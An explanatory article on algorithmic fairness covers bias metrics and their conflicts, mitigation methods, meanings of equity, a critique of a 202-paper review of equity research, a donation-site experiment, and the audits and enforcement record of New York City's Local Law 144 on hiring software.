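# Reducing measured bias and advancing equity: what fairness research measures and what it sets out to achieve

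## Bias metrics, bias mitigation and equity: the basic ideas

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated systems treat different groups of people. Banks, employers, courts and public agencies use statistical models to score people, then use the scores to decide whether to grant a loan, offer an interview or hold a defendant in jail until trial. Researchers compare the results for groups such as women and men, and try to shrink the differences they find. Many say their larger aim is to improve the position of disadvantaged groups, but either can happen without the other. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness*, which covers 202 papers, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to test whether their work advances the equity that motivated it.

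### What a bias metric measures

A disparity is a difference between groups in outcomes, error rates or access. A bias metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups, or how often it makes mistakes about them.

A hypothetical city uses a model to flag housing-allowance claims for investigation. Payments stop during an investigation, so being flagged is a burden, and a needless one for claimants whose claims were correct. Groups A and B have 100 claimants each, and the city later learns which claims were correct.

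| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim has an error, model flags it | 16 | 40 |
| Claim has an error, model misses it | 4 | 10 |
| Claim is correct, model flags it | 4 | 10 |
| Claim is correct, model leaves it alone | 76 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Three rates follow from these counts.

- Selection rate = people flagged ÷ everyone in the group. That is 20/100 = 20% in group A and 50/100 = 50% in group B.
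- False positive rate (FPR) = people flagged despite a correct claim ÷ everyone with a correct claim. That is 4/80 = 5% in group A and 10/50 = 20% in group B.
- False discovery rate (FDR) = people flagged despite a correct claim ÷ everyone flagged. That is 4/20 = 20% in group A and 10/50 = 20% in group B.

The bias metric is the gap or ratio between the groups on the chosen rate. Here the gap is 30 percentage points on selection, 15 on false positives and zero on false discoveries. Among the same 200 people, a claimant with a correct claim is four times as likely to lose payments in group B as in group A, but an investigator who opens the flagged files wastes one visit in five in both groups.

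### Why the metrics conflict

Half of group B's claims contain an error, compared with a fifth of group A's. Suppose a model catches the same share of errors in both groups and is right equally often when it flags someone. It must then flag a larger share of people in group B, so it wrongly flags a larger share of them too. Because group B also has proportionally fewer correct claims, its false positive rate is higher. The two groups' false positive rates would be equal only if errors were equally common in both groups or the model made no mistakes.

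The true rate in a group is its base rate, p. The share of real errors that the model misses is the false negative rate (FNR), which is 20% in both groups here. Chouldechova showed in 2017 that one identity ties these quantities together for any classifier, a result that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates with a worked example. In terms of the rates above it reads:

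FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

For group A that gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, and for group B it gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. Only the base rate differs between the two calculations, so it accounts for the whole gap.

The best-known dispute in the field arose from this arithmetic. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021), they found that among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have a "high risk" label. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, answered that a high-risk label meant a similar probability of reoffending for both races. Both calculations were correct, but ProPublica was in effect comparing false positive rates, while Northpointe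 was comparing something close to false discovery rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the same incompatibility to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

Which error rate should be equal across groups depends on what harm a mistake does and who suffers it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contrasts detention, where a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended, with a screening test that only triggers a second look, where missed cases may matter more.

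How much the conflict matters in practice is less settled. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that if a small margin of error is allowed, many models come close to parity on false positives, false negatives and predictive value together, even when base rates differ moderately. Smola and Smola also show that approximate fairness is attainable, though it reduces predictive power, and the reduction grows with the gap in base rates. They prove that no finite checklist of metrics can certify a model as fair in the very demanding sense that no comparison shows a difference between two groups, because some further comparison will always show one as long as the groups' data differ at all. Rough parity on a few chosen metrics is therefore often achievable, even though exact parity on every metric is not.

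### Three places to intervene

Bias mitigation means changing the data, the model or its outputs so that a chosen bias metric improves. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications on such methods. Of these, 123 present methods that change the training data, 212 the training process and 56 the finished model or its outputs, and some present more than one type.

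Reweighing is a simple way to change the training data. In the invented city, 130 of the 200 claims are correct, so if group had nothing to do with correctness, each group would have 65 correct claims. Group B has 50. The engineers give each of those a weight of 65/50 = 1.3, which increases the penalty during training for wrongly flagging one. Adjusting the training data may not remove the bias, and the usual metrics can miss what remains if the test data are biased too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes work by Sariola and colleagues on age discrimination in hiring. After they equalized base rates across groups, their classifiers looked unbiased on the usual metrics, but still showed a 10% absolute disparity once they corrected biased labels in the test data.

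Engineers can instead change the training objective, the quantity the model minimizes as it learns. They add a penalty, so the model minimizes prediction error + λ × (gap in false positive rates). The number λ sets how much accuracy they will give up for a smaller gap.

The last option leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts how its outputs are used. If the city investigates anyone who scores above 60, it could raise the threshold to 70 for group B only. This suits organizations that buy a model from a vendor and cannot retrain it. However, treating people differently by group can itself be unlawful, as Green notes of separate risk thresholds for Black defendants in the US.

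### Equality, and three meanings of equity

Equality means giving everyone the same treatment or the same share. Equity means giving people what their situation calls for, but this gives little guidance until someone specifies which part of the situation counts. Kim and colleagues found three definitions of equity in the research literature. Some papers define it by need, for instance sending donated food to the recipients who need it most. Others define it by contribution, rewarding people for the quality or quantity of their work. Others use "equity" to mean equality, for instance equal statistics across groups.

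Suppose a school has 100 hours of tutoring for two pupils. Amina needs 80 hours to reach the expected reading level and Ben needs 20. Amina has handed in 20 pieces of homework this term and Ben has handed in 30.

| Sense of equity | Rule | Amina | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| By need | Hours required to reach the expected level | 80 | 20 |
| By contribution | In proportion to homework handed in | 40 | 60 |
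| As equality | Same share for each | 50 | 50 |

Only the division by need gets both children to the expected level. Under equal shares Amina stops 30 hours short while Ben has 30 more than he needs, and under the contribution rule she stops 40 hours short. A school that promised to "advance equity" could defend any of the three rows, so the promise means little unless the school says which one it has in mind. (It would also have to defend its measure of need, which is rarely as tidy as a number of hours.)

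A related distinction is between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision. Substantive equality also takes into account the social conditions that produced the differences between people, and how the decision affects them afterwards. In Green's example, a college that ranks every applicant by grades and test scores satisfies formal equality, but if Black pupils have had worse schooling, the uniform standard perpetuates that disadvantage.

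Green thinks most work on algorithmic fairness is formal in this sense. His best argument is that a risk score that made no mistakes would satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe, but courts that followed it would still jail a larger share of Black defendants. On the evidence he cites, Black defendants reoffend at higher rates, which he attributes to past and present discrimination. His remedy, substantive algorithmic fairness, has three steps: diagnosing the inequality around the decision, looking for reforms that would reduce it, and only then asking whether an algorithm could help. The reforms can address the conditions behind the unequal base rates or the harm that follows an unfavorable decision.

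Green calls this an escape from the impossibility of fairness. Equal base rates would remove the conflict, and milder consequences would make it matter less. But changes to schooling and housing policy take years, and in the meantime a court facing unequal base rates still has to choose which errors to equalize. Green keeps the formal metrics for decisions where neither kind of background harm is present.

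### Monitoring, mitigating and improving a group's position

People debating fairness often confuse three activities. One is monitoring, which means measuring and reporting disparities without changing what causes them. The invented city monitors if it publishes its table every quarter. Monitoring is useful but easy to do badly, because the results depend heavily on where one measures. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of seven stages of hiring at Barcelona's public employment agency, found that overall outcomes for women and men were statistically indistinguishable, but also found substantial disparities that the overall figures did not show.

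Mitigation changes the value of a bias metric. Suppose the city closes its 15-point gap in false positive rates by lowering the threshold for flagging people in group A until the model flags 12 more of them, all with correct claims.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: flagged despite a correct claim | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Group B: flagged despite a correct claim | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
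| Gap in false positive rates | 15 points | 0 |

The metric has reached parity. Ten people in group B lose their payments over correct claims, exactly as before, and 12 more people in group A now do too. (The false discovery rate in group A has meanwhile climbed from 20% to 50%, so the city has also broken the parity it started with.)

Real methods are rarely this crude, but they also tend to narrow gaps partly by making predictions worse for the better-off group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down". They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers can catch more cancers by reclassifying Black patients whose predictions are uncertain as high risk. When they can't do more of this without an unacceptable loss of accuracy, they can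 still close the remaining gap by moving some white patients from high risk to low, which helps no Black patient. Standard methods tend to combine the two moves, because they look for the way to equalise the groups that loses the least accuracy, and that means changing uncertain predictions in both. The disadvantaged group therefore usually gains something, but reporting only the gap hides how much. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead.

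*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives an example from real loan records, in which a model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.778 times as often as those in the highest. After Narla adjusted the thresholds, the ratio was 0.973, close to parity. But the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from under 4% overall. In the data, 20% actually defaulted. Part of the increase arose because the adjustment also changed the kind of accuracy that the thresholds maximized, and Narla did not separate this effect from that of the fairness constraint. Even so, a lender who turned away predicted defaulters would refuse far more low-income applicants with the adjusted thresholds.

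Improving a group's position starts from what happens to its members rather than from the gap between groups. The city might set a proactive equity goal, which is an improvement for a disadvantaged group that it specifies in advance and designs for. For example, the goal could be that within a year, no more than two claimants in group B will lose payments over a correct claim. Mitigation could help by setting a higher bar for group B. A clearer claim form could also help, if confusing questions cause many of group B's errors, as could a rule that payments continue during an investigation. The form and the payment rule leave the model unchanged, and the payment rule would meet the goal even if the gap in false positive rates stayed at 15 points.

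In 2021, *The Many Facets of Data Equity*, by Jagadish, Stoyanovich and Howe, made a similar distinction between correcting a system for equity and designing systems "that exist to further equity", such as a tool that helps patients claim as much as they can from insurers. The paper also warns that controls inside a system do not guarantee that people's lives will improve. In Boston, for example, optimized school-bus routes improved both equity and the use of resources, but families rejected the routes because they disrupted family schedules.

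To find out whether it met its goal, and whether its own changes were the reason, the city needs an equity evaluation, which tests whether a system brought about the improvement named in the goal. The test requires a baseline of what happened, or would have happened, without the system. If wrongful stoppages in group B fell from ten to two, but fell just as far in a neighboring city that changed nothing, the new rules probably caused little of the drop.

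Four things help to tell these activities apart in any particular case: the stated aim, what the people responsible measured, what they changed, and what happened to the people concerned. Suppose the invented city had aimed to reduce wrongful stoppages in group B. It measured the gap in false positive rates and lowered the threshold for group A, but ten people were still without their payments.

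## What 202 papers on equity and technology set out to do, and did

Many researchers give equity as a reason for their work, and Kim and colleagues wanted to know what those researchers do about it. The 202 papers they reviewed come from two communities. One studies human-computer interaction (HCI), or how people use technology and how to design it for them, and relies heavily on interviews and workshops. The other has grown up since 2018 around conferences on the ethics of algorithms and leans towards statistics and theory. Of the 61 papers from this second community, 40 came from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Only six of the more than 800 authors in the corpus had published in both communities.

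### How Kim and colleagues chose and labeled the papers

Kim and colleagues first searched the main HCI library for "equity" together with "technology" and found only five articles, so they dropped "technology" and looked for any word beginning with "equit" or "inequit" in the title, abstract or keywords. In September 2023, this search returned 170 HCI results and 78 from the fairness conferences. After removing duplicates, items that were not research articles and one paper they could not open, they had 141 HCI papers and 61 fairness papers. They set no starting date, but the oldest paper is from 2008, and fewer than five appeared each year before 2018.

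A paper could qualify under this rule by using the word "equity" once, as one study of gig-platform workers did in its abstract. Such papers raise the share that seems to treat equity superficially, though equity may never have been their stated topic. The rule also excluded papers that served a disadvantaged group without using the word, such as a study of how blind and sighted people make a shared home accessible. The search did not cover journals on health, education and public policy, or the major machine-learning conferences. Field trials tend to appear in those journals and new mitigation methods at those conferences, so the corpus probably underrepresents both.

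Two authors then labeled every paper by what it did about equity. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.66. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two people reach, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For example, if chance alone would have made them agree on 40% of the papers, a kappa of 0.66 would mean they agreed on about 80%. That is enough to trust large differences between the categories, but not small ones.

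Only 54 of the 202 papers (27%) defined equity, 30 in HCI and 24 in the fairness venues. Some defined it by need, some by contribution and some by equality. Kim and colleagues suggest that fairness researchers define the term more often because they have to compute something. In several papers, the definition is whatever the metric measures. Some studies of group work report "equity of participation" as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person dominates. A meeting in which everyone talks for the same amount of time gets a perfect score, even if some people had a greater need to be heard.

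### What the papers did about equity

| What the paper did | HCI (141 papers) | Fairness venues (61 papers) | All (202 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used equity merely as a motivation | 29 (21%) | 13 (21%) | 42 (21%) |
| Monitored or exposed inequities | 66 (47%) | 6 (10%) | 72 (36%) |
| Developed an intervention | 61 (43%) | 51 (84%) | 112 (55%) |
| – a system or algorithm | 16% | 39% | 23% |
| – a framework | 8% | 38% | 17% |
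| – a process involving the people affected | 19% | 7% | 15% |

A typical paper in the first row mentions inequity in its introduction and then studies something else. One cites health inequities as the reason to build fairness into medical algorithms but does not measure equity. The monitoring papers include an interview study of how safe female Wikipedia editors feel and a national survey that found older Americans and Black Americans were more likely to be victims of cybercrime.

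The columns add up to more than 100% because a paper could have two labels. For example, one team documented the trouble that people with little menstrual education have in tracking their periods, and also held workshops to design a better tracker. The fairness column has 13 motivation-only papers and 51 interventions, which makes 64 labels for 61 papers. At least three papers must therefore have both labels, even though the motivation-only label was meant for papers that fitted nowhere else.

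From this table Kim and colleagues conclude that most papers only used equity as a motivation or only monitored inequities, and that this was so in both communities. The numbers don't bear this out. Since 112 of the 202 papers developed an intervention, 90 (45%) did not. In HCI, 80 of 141 papers (57%) had no intervention, so there the claim holds. In the fairness venues it was 10 of 61 (16%). (The first two rows do add up to 114, which would be a majority, but that sum includes papers that also developed an intervention.)

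The review's case is stronger if intervention is defined more strictly. Its "framework" category includes a toolkit that links a city's records to census data and tests whether response times differ between groups of zip codes. The toolkit's developers tried it on fire responses and service requests in San José. It is useful, but it is a monitoring tool. It uses a form of demographic parity, the bias metric that compares how often each group gets a given result. A plug-in that measures the unpaid hours of online pieceworkers seems similar, yet the review classifies it as monitoring.

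Excluding all the frameworks would lower the share of papers with an intervention to 46% in the fairness venues, 35% in HCI and 38% overall, and the claim about "most papers" would then be true of both communities. Excluding them all would be too strict, since some frameworks do change decisions. In one, people affected by a food-donation service built the policy for allocating its deliveries. But the answer depends on a loosely defined category, and with a kappa of 0.66 there is little reason to think that another pair of readers would apply it the same way.

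### Few tests of whether the interventions worked

More seriously, Kim and colleagues found that few researchers evaluated whether their intervention improved equity. They give this finding one sentence in their review, without a count. Their coding scheme had no label for evaluation, so "few" could mean five of the 112 papers or forty.

They would be hard to count because researchers evaluate such different things. One team built a learning app for young children in rural and underserved communities. The app pairs pupils as helper and learner with equal probability, so that low achievers also get to teach. The team recorded how the children interacted and how many activities they mastered, and reported more interaction between classmates and a greater willingness to choose hard tasks. Another team developed software to hide race from prosecutors and compared the prosecutors' charging decisions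 with and without it. A third tested its guidelines for less biased language software in a case study at a large technology firm. All three tested something, but the case study is much weaker evidence about anybody's position than a record of what children learned.

An evaluation also has to cover people other than the intended beneficiaries, or it may miss harm to them. In an online science program, a text chat helped quiet students and those who did not want to show their homes on camera, but it put slow typists at a disadvantage. In a simulation of Singapore's bus network, extra service to disadvantaged areas made routes less direct.

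Kim and colleagues want researchers to stop being merely reactive and to run such tests on their own work. This is good advice. But they call for evaluation only in their discussion, and in the numbered recommendation that follows, they ask researchers only to develop interventions. Most fairness papers already do that. The invented city in the previous section did too, since it changed how an algorithm treats people in the name of fairness, even though it closed its gap by wrongly flagging 12 more people.

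The review also switches between monitoring and mitigation as if they were the same. It criticizes papers for stopping at exposing inequities, then advises going beyond mitigating bias. But a paper that mitigates bias can appear in the table as an intervention, and the review calls for more interventions. It seems to object, reasonably, to work of either kind that doesn't examine whether anyone is better off. It ends with its own framework of seven recommendations and reports no test of it.

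The last of the seven concerns whether technology is the right answer at all. In research on algorithms that predict child maltreatment, parents and others affected preferred low-tech changes, such as better hiring and training of child-welfare staff. A fairness researcher who only compares models would not discover this preference.

### An experiment that tested its own aim

In *On the Desiderata for Online Altruism*, Mota, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) state an equity goal and then test it. American public schools get much of their money from local property taxes, so districts with expensive houses can spend more on each student. DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects, could in principle make up some of the difference. Mota and colleagues first used the site's records from 2002 to 2016 to check whether it did.

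Between 69% and 76% of teachers' projects reached their fundraising target at every level of district poverty, with slightly lower rates in poorer districts. Poorer districts also asked for less per student, so they generally received less per student, though the very richest districts received less than the very poorest. Teachers in richer districts raised a larger share of their donations through links they had sent out themselves.

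Mota and colleagues defined equity by need. They wanted more of the money to reach the poorest schools while donors stayed free to give to any project. To avoid experimenting with real schools' budgets, they built a working copy of the live site and recruited 150 US adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant could donate up to 100 virtual dollars and received a bonus of one real dollar, minus a cent for each virtual dollar donated. The researchers then gave the chosen projects a real cent for each virtual dollar they had received.

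Each participant saw one of three randomly assigned versions of the site, with 50 people in each group. The first was the usual site, which lists the most urgent projects first and gives a school's poverty level only on the project's own page. The second added the poverty level to the list. The third left the poverty level off the list but sorted the projects by economic need, with the neediest schools first. Participants could search, filter and re-sort the projects in all three versions.

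| Version of the site | Number of donations | Virtual dollars given | Donations going to the highest-poverty schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual design | 115 | $3,885 | 18% |
| Poverty level added to the list | 135 | $4,385 | 52% |
| Neediest schools listed first | 95 | $4,295 | 82% |

The highest-poverty schools are roughly those where at least 70% of students come from poor families. Judging by past records, they had about 56% of the projects on the site, so under the usual design they received far less than they would have if donors had picked at random. Both changes raised their share by a statistically significant amount. People also gave more in total, so these schools received more money as well as a larger share.

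Whether 82% is a better result than 52% depends on what equity means. If donations should match each group's share of the projects, adding the poverty level almost achieves this, and the new ranking overshoots it by 26 points. If donations should follow need, the new ranking does better. Mota and colleagues had said that they meant need, so readers can judge their result by that standard. They also accept that people could defend other distributions as fair.

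The new ranking had the bigger effect, but the people who saw it hardly seemed to notice. Afterwards, 32% of those who had used the usual site said a school's poverty had influenced their choice, compared with 57% of those who had seen poverty levels in the list. Among those who had seen the new ranking, the figure was about the same as for the usual site. This raises the question of whether the ranking manipulated them. The researchers answer that every site has to list projects in some order, and any order will steer people.

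The experiment was limited because participants knew they were in a study and had at most a dollar at stake. Mota and colleagues expect people to give less when the money is their own, but see no reason they would divide it differently between rich and poor schools. The result could also fall short of the aim because donors who follow a teacher's link presumably go straight to the project and never see the list, and these donors matter most in richer districts. And a project that misses its target on DonorsChoose gets nothing, so a larger share of donations may not bring a matching increase in funded projects, let alone in learning.

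Amin Sabzehzar and three co-authors analyzed how real donors responded to thousands of requests on the site, in work described in Tulane University's *What crowdfunding reveals about equity appeals* (2026). Requests labeled as serving low-income students received significantly more funding, which fits the experiment. Labels saying that a project served mainly racial-minority students made no difference overall. They increased funding in diverse, densely populated urban areas but had little effect elsewhere, and sometimes a negative one. DonorsChoose calls a school an Equity Focus School if at least half its students come from low-income households and at least half are Black, Latino, Native American, Pacific Islander or multiracial. If donors respond differently to these two facts, a label that combines them might raise donations in some places and reduce them in others.

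### What other reviews counted

Mota and colleagues could test their aim because they controlled what donors saw. Most fairness researchers don't have that control, and often they have no contact with the people in their data. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) examined 224 papers from the conference's first four years. Fairness was a topic in 69% of them, and most of those papers dealt with differences in outcomes between groups. Seventy-five papers used a ready-made dataset, most often one of three public ones: Adult Income, German Credit or the COMPAS records behind the dispute described earlier. Only 23 used original data. A researcher can compute any bias metric on the COMPAS records and show that a new method improves it, but this won't change what happened to the defendants, whose cases ended years ago.

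Laufer and colleagues also found that 18.9% of the papers used quantitative empirical methods, such as randomized experiments and other techniques for establishing causes. This is the closest figure to a count of papers equipped to measure effects on people, but it matches only roughly. It would include an experiment on how people read a chart but exclude interviews that revealed real harm, which would fall under qualitative methods (32.9%). The researchers also surveyed people involved with the conference. Respondents rated work on new algorithms fairly high for intellectual merit but considerably lower for its benefit to society. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so this may not be the general view.

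Even researchers who work with people often fail to record the information an equity evaluation would need. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) covered 164 papers from FAccT and three other conferences. More than half were qualitative, so contact with people was common. But of the 103 papers that gave details about their participants, 59 reported gender, ten ethnicity and three income. Not every study needs to know what its participants earn, but a team that did not ask cannot show that poorer people gained from its work.

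Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) were harsher in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*. They scored 526 papers from FAccT and a sister conference on whether each dealt with concrete uses or people's experience, how far it addressed groups at risk of harm, and whether it named them. They judged the aims of most papers commendable, but the treatment of harm to marginalized groups "shallow". Their kappas were all above 0.9, so their labels are more reliable than those of Kim and colleagues. But they scored only abstracts, introductions and closing sections, which are a better guide to how researchers present their work than to what it achieved. They also warn that "debiasing" a dataset can do harm by making a problem look solved, which removes the incentive to address its causes.

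None of these three reviews has a category for whether a paper measured what happened to the people it was meant to help. Varanasi, Drobotowicz and Ylipulli (2025), in *Equity in the Design of Digital Public Services*, come closer by mapping how HCI researchers define and evaluate equity in public services. They conclude that the concept remains vague. This is much the same problem as the missing definitions in the larger corpus, although public agencies usually have a stated duty to particular people.

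All these reviews looked at communities that specialize in ethics or in users. The advice to go beyond monitoring may be premature in other communities, where researchers have not started monitoring. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, looked for studies that had trained a model on a Dutch public-health problem, whether or not the studies mentioned equity. They began with Amsterdam's municipal health service, found none, and widened the search to the whole country, where they found 35 published between 2021 and 2025. They asked ten questions about each study, including whether it identified groups at risk and whether it reported sensitive attributes such as ethnicity.

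Most of the studies described their sampling and missing data well, but most did not discuss bias in terms of fairness, analyze subgroups or openly consider possible harms. The sample is small and comes from the top results of a Google Scholar search, so the exact proportions may not mean much. A broader review of the WHO European Region, *Equity across the regulation, implementation and evaluation of digital health* (2026), likewise found that regulators concentrate on safety, privacy and performance, and that there are no standard equity metrics or robust bias audits for AI in health. In Amsterdam, residents of Surinamese, Turkish and Moroccan background have higher rates of diabetes and heart disease. A health service there that adopted a model without subgroup results would not know whether the model made more mistakes about these residents.

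## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring software

Monitoring is usually voluntary, but New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires it for certain software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use such software have had to commission a yearly audit of how it treats people by sex and race, and publish a summary. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the New York City Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, describes the law's aim as combating discrimination in hiring.

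The law does not require employers to reduce the disparities that an audit finds. Wright and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance* that publicity was expected to reduce them. Job seekers could avoid employers with bad results, and employers would demand fairer software from their suppliers.

### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which score, classify or rank people using machine learning, statistics or similar methods. It applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

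Suppose two companies rent the same résumé-scoring program. One gives the score 60% of the weight when choosing whom to interview, and the other gives it 40% and a recruiter's rating 60%. Only the first company has to commission a bias audit, even though the program gives an applicant the same score at both.

Employers and employment agencies are responsible for the audit, because the city has no power over software vendors based elsewhere. They must use an independent auditor and tell candidates that they use the software. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer need not offer one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

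The main bias metric in these audits is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women, but not by age or disability. For tools that only score people, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

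If an audit produces a ratio of 0.6, Local Law 144 requires the employer only to publish it. The law sets no minimum, so the employer can keep using the tool unchanged. However, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. A published ratio of 0.6 could therefore help someone suing under another law, although federal agencies have given such cases low priority since 2025.

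The 0.8 threshold is a convention. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that no empirical evidence shows that it marks unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9. It is also unreliable for small groups. If the most-selected group has a selection rate of 50% and the tool advances eight of 20 applicants from another group, the ratio is 0.8, but if it advances seven, the ratio is 0.7. Wilson and colleagues reviewed research on the fairness of hiring tools and found that 75% of results included no estimate of this kind of variability. New York lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids the least reliable ratios, but the groups left out are mostly Indigenous.

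### How many employers published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for the audits of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

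The figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such software, may have decided that its recruiters' opinions count for more than the score, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is violating the law. *Applied and Filtered*, the Barcelona hiring audit, cites the study as showing that only 5% of covered employers had posted audits, but nobody knows how many of the 391 employers in the study the law covered. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

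Some employers probably hid bad results. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors, several of whom had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. One employer published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but took it down before the Cornell search began. Hiding an audit can make financial sense because a single violation, at $1,500 a day, costs at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

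Other employers stopped using the software. One told Wright and colleagues that it had done so for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had too, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly the recruiters who took over the screening treat them, which the law does not require anyone to measure.

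### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The law requires yearly audits, but they found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some new reports had replaced the old ones at the same web address, erasing the record needed to see whether the ratios were improving.

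At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, or about 2%. These results are closer than they look, because the first figure counts audits and the second counts ratios. The 13 different reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2% of ratios were low and they were spread at random, about half of those reports would contain at least one. In the larger collection, the low ratios all came from comparing races or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing women with men.

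Even these ratios may be too favorable, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was available for. Suppose the most-selected group has a selection rate of 50%, and a tool advances 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to another group, giving that group a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the second group and none advanced, its ratio would be 0.6.

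- If all 50 belong to the second group and the tool rejected them, its rate is 45/150 = 30% and its ratio is 0.6.
- If all 50 belong to it and the tool advanced them, its rate is 95/150 = 63% and its ratio is about 1.27.

Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The 70% figure is a worst case, since the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. It fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the rest.

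Employers may also use an audit based on data pooled from several companies that rent the same tool, so the audit on a company's website may include little or no data about its own hiring. If there is too little real data, auditors can use test data instead. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would make the groups look similar however the tool treated them.

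The median is also a poor cutoff if an employer interviews only the top tenth of scorers. Two groups can be equally likely to score above it, which gives a perfect ratio of 1, while one of them gets nearly all the interviews.

The law also looks only at the tool, although people make many of the decisions in hiring. The Barcelona audit covered the whole process at an agency where staff choose the search terms and draw up the shortlists. For mid-salary jobs, the impact ratio for women at the shortlisting stage was 0.786. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labor force but did not appear in the agency's records at all. An audit that met New York's requirements would not have had to report either fact, because it need not break down results by salary or age. (The Barcelona study's author runs an auditing company, so she has an interest in broader audits.)

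### Enforcement since 2023

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and at first it mostly waited for complaints. Job seekers were unlikely to file many, since someone rejected by a tool usually can't see how it treated other people. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

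Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department received very few complaints and did not check whether its system for receiving them worked. The department admitted that it lacked technical expertise. It had arranged for the city's technology office to help but did not use that help consistently.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became its commissioner in 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that his AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. By November the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list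 their automated hiring tools, although the initiatives it highlights mostly concern pricing, subscriptions and customer service.

### Did monitoring fail, or did it hardly happen?

New York's experience doesn't show whether publishing disparities reduces them. Most employers published nothing and the department rarely checked, so the law's first years are mainly evidence of what happens when there is little monitoring. A well-enforced version might also have had little effect, since employers can publish a poor ratio and carry on as before.

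No one knows whether the law has made applicants better off. Wright and colleagues think it should be judged by whether it reduces discrimination in hiring and promotion, but conclude that its design prevents anyone from finding out. There is no baseline from before July 2023, and the published audits probably overrepresent favorable results.

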